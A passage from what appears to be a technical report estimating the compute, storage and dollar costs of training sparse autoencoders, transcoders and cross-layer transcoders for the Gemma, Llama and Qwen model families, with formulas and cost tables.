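| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storage shrinks by a factor equal to the number of passes, which ranged from 8 to 64 across the grid. The buffer has to double when the width doubles. For the three narrower widths, the buffer did not grow between 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, so longer training saves proportionally more storage. The saving also depends on how much loss a developer will accept. For the widest SAE at 640 million activations, lowering the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 reduces the saving from a factor of 8 to a factor of 4.

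To describe the tradeoff, Koriagin and colleagues borrowed a formula from research on language models trained on repeated text. It converts a buffer and a number of repetitions into an effective number of fresh activations:

R = N_total ÷ U − 1

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))]

R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly they lose their value. While R is far below R*, a repeated activation is worth nearly as much as a new one. When R is far above it, more passes add almost nothing, and a buffer of U activations is never worth more than U × (1 + R*) fresh ones. With the fitted values, the explained variance is

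EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × M^−0.486 − 0.440 × N_eff^−0.477

R* = 103.3 × M^−0.526

These numbers reproduce the measurements if M is in thousands and N_eff is in millions. R* is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so wider SAEs benefit less from repetition. The formula's average error across the 96 measurements was about 0.005.

With 16,000 latents and 64 passes through 20 million activations, R = 63 and N_eff is about 465 million, little more than a third of the 1.28 billion activations processed. The formula predicts a loss of 0.009 in explained variance compared with fresh data, but the measured loss was below 0.005. A developer using the formula would therefore choose a buffer of 40 million activations when 20 million was enough. Koriagin and colleagues report that the formula matched the measurements in six of the twelve combinations of width and training length. In the other six,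 it overestimated the required buffer by one step of the grid, which is safer for a developer than underestimating it.

The levelling-off also appeared at an early and a late layer of the same model, in three Qwen3 models and with two other SAE designs. An SAE with 32,000 latents needed 80 million activations on mathematical text and 40 million on Python code. The team also ran standard interpretability tests on 24 of the SAEs, and none of the scores dropped sharply at the chosen buffer size. Automated interpretability scores for two of the three widths, though, improved slightly up to 160 million activations, two to four times the chosen buffer.

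Replay also saves computation, because a smaller buffer requires harvesting fewer tokens. For one SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1 8B, a full forward pass takes about 20 times as many FLOPs per token as training the SAE. Harvesting 20 million tokens instead of 1.28 billion would therefore cut the total compute for harvesting and training about 16-fold. With 131,072 latents and a buffer of 160 million tokens, the reduction would be only 2.7-fold. There would be almost no reduction if many SAEs shared one harvest. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times, so the speedup in practice is unknown.

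The evidence has other gaps. Each setting in the grid had a single run, so nobody knows how much the results depend on the random initialization. The widest SAE had an eighth as many latents as the widest in Gemma Scope. The full grid covers one layer of one model at one level of sparsity. The formula was also less accurate for wide SAEs that had trained only briefly.

Rare features are a more serious concern. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about twice in a buffer of 20 million, and would be missing about 14 percent of the time. In 1.28 billion fresh activations, it would appear about 128 times. Such a feature contributes almost nothing to explained variance, so that measure could level off long before the SAE has learned the feature. The smaller buffer might therefore be a poor choice for a researcher who wants to find rare and dangerous behaviour.

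With that reservation, the formula gives a rough estimate of the buffer Gemma Scope might have needed. For 131,072 latents and 8 billion activations, a buffer of about 260 million activations would be enough, which would reduce storage per site 31-fold, from 115 terabytes to 3.7. This estimate applies the formula to a training run six times as long as the longest one it was based on, and to a different subject model and SAE design.

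### Fewer bits per number

The other factor that can be reduced is b. Lieberum and colleagues stored 32-bit numbers, and halving the precision would halve the disk space. If the subject model runs in a 16-bit format, as many do, storing its activations in that format loses no precision.

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) tested how far recordings can be compressed before an SAE trained on them learns different latents. The main experiment used one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Yeung trained one SAE on 32-bit recordings and others, from the same random start, on compressed copies. Yeung then counted how many of the original SAE's latents had a close match in each new SAE (a correlation above 0.9 over the same tokens), excluding latents that fired on fewer than one token in a thousand.

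Rounding to 16 bits preserved only about 60 percent of the latents. But changing one number in a million by the smallest possible step preserved only 70 percent, so the test is very sensitive to changes that could hardly matter. Yeung therefore compared each format with a different random start, which preserved 23 percent. A format that preserves more than that does less damage than the ordinary randomness of training.

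| Format | Bytes per token | Latents preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3,072 | 100% |
| 16-bit | 1,536 | 59% |
| 8-bit, standardised | 772 | 53% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 38% |
| 4-bit, simple | 388 | 16% |
| Different random start, 32-bit | 3,072 | 23% |

The simple 4-bit format fails because a few entries of the activation vector are much larger than the rest. Four bits can express only 16 levels, and if one scale covers the whole vector, the large entries use up most of them. Standardising each entry first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its typical spread, solves the problem without taking more space. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, the simple format preserved even less, with less than 3 percent at one layer, while a standardised 4-bit format again beat a new random start.

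Draye and colleagues report a less favourable result for 8 bits. Their format, followed by ordinary file compression, made the recordings up to 3.6 times smaller but introduced an error of 12.5 percent. The format uses one scale for an entire layer, so large entries may cause this error too. For a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B trained on 300 million tokens, they estimate a reduction from roughly 20 terabytes to 4.

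Compression also adds time, because the activations have to be unpacked before use. In Yeung's tests on GPT-2, even the slowest format supplied 55,000 tokens per second, more than five times what training consumed, but GPT-2's activations have only 768 entries each. One of the 4-bit formats supplied 162,000 tokens per second. If unpacking time is proportional to the number of entries, that format would supply about 35,000 tokens per second for Gemma 2 9B, well below the 91,000 that Lieberum and colleagues' chips processed. Yeung recommends unpacking on the GPU.

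Lower precision and replay reduce different factors in the storage formula, so their savings multiply. Yeung's experiments combined the two, since all the SAEs in the main comparison trained on a buffer of 20 million tokens. In one test that processed about 98 million activations, SAEs from different random starts agreed equally well whether the data were fresh or repeated. The experiments used small models and short runs, and the advantage of 4-bit storage over a new random start shrank as training got longer. The table applies the savings to all 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B at $20 per terabyte per month, using the buffer of 260 million tokens extrapolated above.

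| Precision | Activations per site | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 billion | 14.5 PB | $290,000 |
| 16-bit | 8 billion | 7.2 PB | $145,000 |
| 4-bit | 8 billion | 1.8 PB | $36,000 |
| 16-bit | 260 million | 235 TB | $4,700 |
| 4-bit | 260 million | 59 TB | $1,200 |

Replay makes storage and regeneration cheaper by the same factor, so it does not change how long the recordings are worth keeping. Lower precision lengthens that time. At 4 bits, storage stays cheaper than regeneration for about a month instead of four days for a single site, and for about six hours instead of 47 minutes for all 126 sites. At these prices, a developer who rents disks would keep the recordings of a full suite only while the SAEs are training on them.

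## What did the large open releases cost?

Between 2024 and 2026, three developers published four large suites of SAEs for anyone to download: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 from Google DeepMind, Llama Scope from a group led by Fudan University, and Qwen-Scope from Alibaba's Qwen team. Only the original Gemma Scope release included enough figures to test the cost formulas on a whole project. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

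### Two figures for Gemma Scope

For the main release of Gemma Scope, in July 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at each of the 78 sites of Gemma 2 2B and each of the 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B, which makes 408. They released about five versions of each, at different levels of sparsity, and put the total at over 2,000. They also trained smaller sets, including SAEs with a million latents at three layers of both models, a few SAEs for Gemma 2 27B and for the chat version of the 9B model, and a suite of transcoders for the 2B model.

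They described the compute in two ways. In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues say that they used over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the 6N rule allows a comparison:

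20% of GPT-3: 0.20 × 3.15 × 10²³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs

15% of Gemma 2 9B: 0.15 × 4.4 × 10²³ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs

The two figures are consistent, since the first is a lower bound and the second is rounded. At the H100 and storage prices used earlier, 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs would cost about $140,000, and storing the 20 PiB of saved activations would cost $450,000 per month. Neither amount is what Google paid, and both leave out salaries.

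### Rebuilding the total

Lieberum and colleagues list the layers, sites, widths and token budgets of all their SAEs, which is enough to apply the training formula, 12nMT, to each one. The activation length n depends on the site. The attention SAEs read the outputs of all the attention heads side by side, before the layer combines them, so n is 2,048 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in the 9B model. At the other two sites, n is 2,304 in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model.

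The largest entry is the set of SAEs with 131,072 latents at every site of Gemma 2 9B:

n summed over three sites: 4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584 = 11,264

n summed over 42 layers: 473,088

one sparsity level: 12 × 473,088 × 131,072 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs

five sparsity levels: 3.0 × 10²² FLOPs

The table does the same for the rest, with five levels assumed throughout.

| Entry | SAEs per sparsity level | FLOPs, five levels | Share |
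|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 131,072 latents, every site | 126 | 3.0 × 10²² | 50% |
| 9B, 1 million latents, three layers | 3 | 1.1 × 10²² | 18% |
| 2B, 1 million latents, three layers | 3 | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 12% |
| 2B, 65,536 latents, every site | 78 | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| 9B, 16,384 latents, every site | 126 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3% |
| 2B, 16,384 latents, every site, with transcoders | 104 | 9 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Other widths, 27B and chat model | 17 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 7% |
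| Total | 457 | 6.0 × 10²² | |

The six SAEs with a million latents take 30 percent of the compute because they are wide and each was trained on 16 billion tokens. The SAEs and transcoders with 16,384 latents make up half of the collection but take less than 5 percent of the compute.

Harvesting activations with a full forward pass over every token the SAEs needed takes about 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1.6 percent of the training total. Nearly half of that compute goes to Gemma 2 27B because the model is much larger than the others, even though the team trained SAEs at only three of its layers.

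Including harvesting, the total is 6.1 × 10²² FLOPs, about 9 percent below the figure in the announcement. Test runs and discarded SAEs could easily account for the difference. The weakest assumption is the number of sparsity levels. Five levels fit the main release, since 408 × 5 is 2,040. A single level would give under 4 percent of GPT-3's compute, while the team reports over 20 percent. But the team may have trained fewer versions of the SAEs that needed the most compute. If those with a million latents had only three levels each, the total would fall to 5.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

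Lieberum and colleagues report more than 30 million latents and "hundreds of billions" of SAE parameters. According to the release table, one sparsity level has 34 million latents and 224 billion parameters, and all five together have about 170 million latents and 1.1 trillion parameters. The published totals seem to count each SAE at only one sparsity level, while the compute figure covers all five.

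### A fraction of which model's compute?

The 15 percent figure compares a project that covered three model sizes with the training of only one of them. Splitting the reconstructed total by subject model gives very different results. Google trained the 2B, 9B and 27B models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, respectively.

| Subject model | Training the model (FLOPs) | Training its SAEs (FLOPs) | Fraction |
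|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10²² | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| All three | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.3% |

The SAEs for the smallest model took almost half as much compute as the model itself. The fraction is so high because Google trained that model on a quarter as much text as it used for the 9B model but did not reduce the SAE compute in proportion. The fraction for the 27B model is tiny because the team covered only 3 of its 138 sites, so it doesn't show how much compute a full suite would take.

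Training one SAE with 131,072 latents at each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B takes 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1.3 percent of the model's training compute. Most of the rest of the 15 percent went to offering five levels of sparsity, a narrower alternative at each site, and a few very wide SAEs. Researchers who study SAEs need these variants, but a developer who only wants to inspect its own model might not.

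The 15 percent figure also depends on what counts as training compute for Gemma 2 9B. Google trained the model partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce those predictions. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, running it on 8 trillion tokens would have taken another 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and including them would lower the figure to less than 8 percent. The training compute also excludes experiments that preceded the final training run.

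Compute figures alone leave out the cost of storage. At rental prices, one month of storage for Gemma Scope costs about three times as much as its computation.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (October 2024) includes tools for the three usual sites and a transcoder at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each comes in two widths (about 32,000 and 131,000 latents), which makes 256 tools with about 172 billion parameters in total. The paper gives neither the number of training tokens nor the GPU-hours, so the total compute is unknown.

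The Fudan team reports that a group without a large data centre can train an SAE on a model of this size with a single A100, if it generates the activations during training. Saving the activations beforehand would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. At 8 kilobytes per token, 2 terabytes would hold about 240 million tokens from one site. That may be the number of tokens in a training run, but the team does not say so.

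The drawback of this method is that activations must be harvested repeatedly. If each of the 256 tools had its own harvest, and each forward pass stopped at the relevant layer, harvesting would take about two thirds of the project's compute, compared with 1.6 percent for Gemma Scope.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team, lists four SAEs for every site, with widths of 16,000 and 262,000 at two levels of sparsity each. The release also includes transcoders for every layer, larger sets at four layers of each model, and some tools that span several layers. Excluding the tools that span several layers, it contains about 9,400 SAEs and transcoders. The team published them even though, according to the post,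 it had already made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Few cost figures are public. Besides the 110 petabytes of stored data, Google DeepMind reported training over 1 trillion parameters in total, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues give no token counts, FLOPs or chip-hours in their technical paper. They write that they largely kept the first release's training method and describe only what changed.

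That remark allows a rough estimate. One token's activations from every site of the five base models, with the transcoders' inputs, take up about 10 megabytes at 32-bit precision. So 110 petabytes would hold about 11 billion tokens, which is plausible if the team used 8 billion for most tools, as before, and more for the widest. With the token budgets of the first release, the single-layer tools for the base models would take:

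| Tools for the base models | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| SAEs at every site | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Transcoders at every layer | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Larger sets at four layers | 5.9 × 10²² |
| Total | 2.2 × 10²³ |

This estimate is nearly four times the reconstructed total for Gemma Scope and about 7 percent of the compute Google used to train the five base models. The compute would cost about $470,000 at the H100 price used above, while storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million per month. The estimate leaves out the tools that span several layers and the chat versions, for which the team did not disclose the amount of training data. It could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the token budgets changed.

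The published count of "over 1 trillion" parameters is again true but far below the full size of the release. The SAEs for the base models alone have just over 1 trillion parameters at a single level of sparsity. Including both levels, the transcoders, the larger sets and the chat versions, the single-layer tools have nearly 9 trillion.

### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed in May 2026. It has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, and each group covers the residual stream after every layer of one model. The 544 SAEs have about 253 billion parameters in total. Two of the subject models are mixtures of experts, with 30 and 35 billion parameters but only about 3 billion active for each token. Their activations have 2,048 entries, the same number as Qwen3-1.7B's, so training an SAE of a given width on them takes no more compute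 per token than training one on that much smaller model.

Deng and colleagues don't report training tokens, compute or storage in their main text. They say only that the training text came from Qwen's in-house pretraining data. By the formula, training all 544 SAEs would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for every billion tokens used. The suite would therefore have taken 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with 150 million tokens, the number Wang and colleagues used for DLM-Scope, and 1.2 × 10²² with 8 billion. No public information narrows this roughly fiftyfold range.

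The gaps complicate evaluation as well as cost estimates. Deng and colleagues removed unusually large activations from the training data but did not publish the cutoff. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested SAEs from all four suites, had to try cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size to evaluate the Qwen SAEs under conditions like those in training.

### The releases compared

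An asterisk marks estimates. The Gemma Scope 2 column counts only tools for single layers, and the last row assumes 32-bit numbers.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | October 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Subject models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B |
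| SAEs and transcoders | Over 2,000 | 256 | 9,400* | 544* |
| Largest width | 1 million | 131,000 | 1 million | 131,000 |
| Parameters, all versions | 1.1 trillion* | 172 billion* | 9 trillion* | 253 billion* |
| Training tokens per SAE | 4 to 16 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Activations stored | About 20 PiB | None | About 110 PB | Not given |
| Training compute | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's | Not given | Not given | Not given |
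| Size of the weights | 4.5 TB* | 0.7 TB* | 35 TB* | 1.0 TB* |

Disclosure has worsened as the number of releases has grown. Only one full suite has a published compute total, which is from 2024 and covers models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. One total is not enough to show how the compute needed for a full suite changes with the size of the subject model.

### What a download saves

A user of a finished suite needs only the weights, not the activations. An SAE with M latents, trained on activations of n dimensions, has 2nM parameters at four bytes each, so its file takes about 8nM bytes. This agrees with the sizes Wang and colleagues list for SAEs with 16,000 latents, which are 449 megabytes each where n is 3,584 and 512 megabytes where n is 4,096. By the same formula, an SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes 3.8 gigabytes with 131,072 latents and 30 gigabytes with a million. All of Gemma Scope comes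 to about 4.5 terabytes, a five-thousandth of the size of the activations it was trained on.

Few users want all of Gemma Scope 2. For most purposes, its team recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four selected layers, and the model card by McDougall and colleagues suggests widths of 64,000 or 256,000. For Gemma 3 27B, four SAEs of the larger width together take up 45 gigabytes. Running the SAEs at 16-bit precision halves the memory they need, and Lieberum and colleagues found that this has a negligible effect on quality.

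*HalluSAE* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, used the released Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 latents at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. It ran on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards and loaded the SAEs layer by layer to save memory. The 42 files total 158 gigabytes, which takes three and a half hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Training the same SAEs on 8 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs with one shared harvest, or about six weeks of continuous work on those eight cards at 40 percent of peak speed. On rented H100s, the training would cost about $4,300, plus storage if the group saved the activations.

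The ratio is more extreme for smaller experiments. *PULSE* (2026) used pretrained SAEs to find latents that indicate which worked examples will help a model when placed in its prompt. Each run fit on a single graphics card. One search on Gemma 2 2B took 7 to 16 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Training one SAE with 16,384 latents for that model to Gemma Scope's standard, including harvesting the activations, would take at least 1,400 times as much compute.

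Published SAEs also give researchers a shared basis for comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used at most 150,000 activations to calibrate and test each SAE, whereas training one takes billions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared a new kind of SAE with Gemma Scope's on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and only the new kind had to be trained.

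Multiplying the cost of a suite by the number of its users would overstate the saving, because most of these groups would never have trained 42 wide SAEs. They would have trained a small one or chosen another method. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, trained an SAE that chooses among nine layers of a model with 1 billion parameters. Training on 100 million tokens took 7.9 hours on one A800, which costs about $16 at $2 per hour. With the 4 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their narrowest SAEs, the same run would take about 13 days. The main benefit of a download is that small groups can use wider, longer-trained SAEs at more layers than they would have paid for.

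The benefit extends somewhat beyond the model and text the publisher trained on. Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version, and its predictions worsened only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat version. The *Llama Scope* team found the same for Llama-3.1-8B at every layer but the last. At layer 15, for example, the SAE raised the prediction error of the base model by 0.162 and that of the chat model, on chat text, by only 0.090. The team cautions that this may be because chat text is more forgiving of the SAE's errors, not because the SAE fits the chat model better. The team trained its SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens, but their reconstruction error was only 12 percent higher at the end of texts eight times as long.

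Of the kinds of text that Lieberum and colleagues tested, their SAEs did worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. A group that studies languages other than English, a model outside these families, or an unreleased model must still pay to train its own SAEs.

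## Why does tracing computation across layers cost more?

An SAE or an ordinary transcoder covers one layer, but a language model often needs several layers to do one thing. Sometimes successive layers build or strengthen the same feature. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. In other cases, each layer adds a new step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may represent Texas in one layer and Austin in a later one.

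To explain an answer, a researcher has to follow chains of latents through the whole model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens these chains by letting each latent write to every later layer, and these extra connections account for most of the compute and storage it needs. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

### Counting the decoders

Take a model with L layers and a CLT with M latents at each layer. A latent at layer l needs one decoder for its own layer and one for each later layer, which makes L − l + 1. Adding these up over all layers gives

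decoder matrices: L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) ÷ 2

Each matrix has n × M entries, and there are also L encoder matrices of the same size. The total is

CLT parameters = nM × L(L + 3) ÷ 2

Separate transcoders with the same number of latents have one encoder and one decoder per layer, for a total of 2nML parameters. The CLT is therefore (L + 3) ÷ 4 times as large. In dense training, compute per token is higher by the same factor.

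| Layers | Decoder matrices | Decoder weights, relative to separate transcoders | All weights, relative to separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 351 | 13.5× | 7.3× |
| 42 | 903 | 21.5× | 11.3× |
| 64 | 2,080 | 32.5× | 16.8× |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for two CLTs on Gemma 2 models. Their estimates can be compared with the fifth column, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by 6 FLOPs. The last column assumes a price of $3 per H100-hour.

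| Subject model | Latents, all layers | Tokens | FLOPs, Ameisen and colleagues | FLOPs, formula | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $630 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $11,500 |

The formula overestimates by about 5 percent in both cases. Training each CLT would take between 1 and 2 percent of the compute used to train its subject model, partly because the CLTs train on relatively few tokens. Training the CLT for the 9B model on 8 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, three times as many as training SAEs of similar width at all 126 sites of the same model.

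Anthropic's CLTs were larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, using about 3 billion tokens for the largest. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest CLT had 30 million latents and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions. If they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, the largest run would have used 32 times the compute in the second row, or about 123,000 H100-hours, and cost about $370,000.

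### Memory and data traffic

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion parameters, 44 times as many as the model itself. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training it would take 6.5 terabytes of memory, the combined memory of 80 H100s. A developer can train separate transcoders one after another on a few chips, but a CLT's latents jointly reconstruct every layer, so they must all be in memory at once.

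Replications of Anthropic's work ran into the same problem, according to a 2025 report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The CLTs could be trained with 16-bit weights, but training became unstable unless the optimiser's running averages, which take up most of the memory, stayed at 32 bits. In some cases, 8-bit averages also worked.

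The chips also have to exchange more data. Ameisen and colleagues divide the latents among many chips, each of which computes a partial reconstruction, and then add the parts together. Per chip, a CLT needs the same number of FLOPs as separate transcoders but L times as much network traffic, because every chip contributes to every layer's reconstruction.

Storage adds to the cost. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that recordings from all layers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take up more than 130 terabytes for 1 billion tokens. For the 3 billion tokens in the Gemma 2 9B example, 16-bit recordings would take up 1.8 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $36,000 per month, three times the price of the training compute.

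### How Gemma Scope 2 contained the cost

To train the multi-layer tools in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, which are code that skips inactive latents. With these kernels, the effective FLOPs grew roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The number of parameters still grew quadratically, so they also split the decoder weights across many devices.

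Their third measure was to start from single-layer tools that they had already trained. Joining these together directly produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, so the team chose latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest. For each latent they kept, they excluded the later-layer latents whose encoder directions most closely matched its decoder direction. Joint training then began with many active latents per token and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In one run, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in single-layer training. McDougall and colleagues say that this shortened training but do not say by how much.

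Even so, Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The team doesn't give a reason, but memory is a likely one. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and a CLT with 131,072 latents per layer would have 1.4 trillion parameters. Training it would take the memory of about 280 H100s.

For the three larger models, the only tools that span layers are crosscoders, which rebuild the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. McDougall and colleagues trained them on four layers of each model, from 25 to 85 percent of the way through. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and writes to that layer and the later ones, so the formula above applies with L = 4. The multiplier is only 1.75, but the crosscoder does not cover the other 58 layers of the largest model.

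In the original crosscoder design, every latent reads from and writes to every layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) point out in *fmxcoders* that this takes as many resources as a separate SAE of the same width for each layer, and they question whether that is worthwhile. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four small models, then blanked out one layer at a time and measured how much each latent's value changed. On average, a latent depended on only about two of the eight layers, even though its decoder weights were spread fairly evenly across all eight.

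Two changes to training roughly doubled the average number of layers a latent depended on and reduced the reconstruction error by 25 to 50 percent. The first was to build the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components. The second was to blank out layers at random, so that latents relying on a single layer did badly.

Crosscoders can also compare two models, such as a base model and a version trained to reason. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates that this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a pair of models with 7.6 billion parameters, 32,000 latents per layer and 380 million tokens. Transcoders of the same width for one model take half as much compute, because they have half as many parameters and need activations from only one model.

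### Cheaper CLT training in 2026

Few groups have trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of training them at scale. Most of the CLTs in that study were for models with 4 or 12 layers and fewer than 200 million parameters.

Draye and colleagues' software library makes somewhat larger CLTs affordable for a university. Their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, and cost about $400. Dense training of this size requires only 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which one H100 could do in 26 hours at 40 percent of peak speed, so most of the GPU-hours probably went into moving data.

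In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on a larger scale, using Qwen3-8B and 3.2 billion tokens. The CLT has 32,768 latents at each of 36 layers and about 94 billion parameters in total. They divided the decoder among chips by output entry, so that the chips exchange only the active latents. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed this method but had not built it. Zhuo and colleagues combined it with sparse kernels, and a training step on 128 GPUs fell from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a speedup of 2.9 times.

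Sparse training reduces the arithmetic far more than the running time. Zhuo and colleagues' formulas give about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOPs per token for dense training and 2.0 × 10¹⁰ for sparse training, a more than fiftyfold reduction. At the measured speeds, a full run would take about 4,900 GPU-hours instead of 14,200, or $15,000 instead of $43,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The remaining time goes largely into reading weights from memory and communication between chips.

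Zhuo and colleagues' method also reduces the number of trial runs. Developers usually control the number of active latents with a penalty, and may have to train repeatedly to find the right strength. Their method instead keeps the 360 strongest latents for each token, chosen across all layers at once. Their CLT left 27 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 32 percent for a CLT trained with the usual penalty, which had 452 active latents per token. They write that the cost of each run still kept them from training larger CLTs.

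Lindsey and colleagues describe a design that needs less compute, in which latents that write to the same layer share decoder weights. It can use the same number of FLOPs as separate transcoders. In tests on GPT-2, it did about as well as separate transcoders with the same number of parameters. With an added linear connection from each MLP's input to its output, it matched full CLTs of equal size, though the researchers were still investigating why.

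### Building and reading one graph

Researchers mainly use CLTs to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which latents were active, how strongly each influenced the others, and how they led to the model's next token. It also contains error nodes for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

Building the graph takes one backward pass through the subject model for each active latent. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku had 235 active latents per token, so a prompt of 50 tokens would need nearly 12,000 passes. On a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, these passes take at most 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is about half a minute on an H100 and costs two cents. The computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more active latents and each pass covers more tokens. At 5,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 76 hours and $230. Ameisen and colleagues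 avoid much of this computation on longer prompts by following only the most influential latents.

Tracing may take far more resources than this estimate, which counts only arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because of the resources needed to generate graphs, and Zhuo and colleagues used 100. Small experiments are easy, however, because users can generate graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website, without their own hardware. They had generated over 7,000 there by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote.

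Reading a graph takes much longer than building one for a short prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues' standard pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and keeps roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher then has to work out what the latents stand for, group related ones by hand, and test the explanation by changing latents and watching the effect. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

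They report that graphs take "considerable time and effort" to understand, without giving hours. One of their examples, a prompt about an acronym, had 55 nodes after standard pruning and 236 with the lightest pruning they show. At two minutes per node, a researcher would need almost two hours for the first version and almost eight for the second, before any experiments. At $100 per hour, the labour would cost between $180 and $790, thousands of times the estimated computing cost of a short graph. Lindsey and colleagues list measuring the time from a puzzling behaviour to a correct explanation as an open problem.

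### What the extra cost buys

CLTs make graphs shorter, and Ameisen and colleagues count this among the method's most important advantages. They illustrate it with two graphs of the same prompt, an analogy about capitals. One graph used a CLT and the other used separate transcoders, with 10 million latents in total in each case. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the long chain to latents in the first layer. McDougall and colleagues also found that CLTs gave graphs with fewer nodes and connections than single-layer transcoders.

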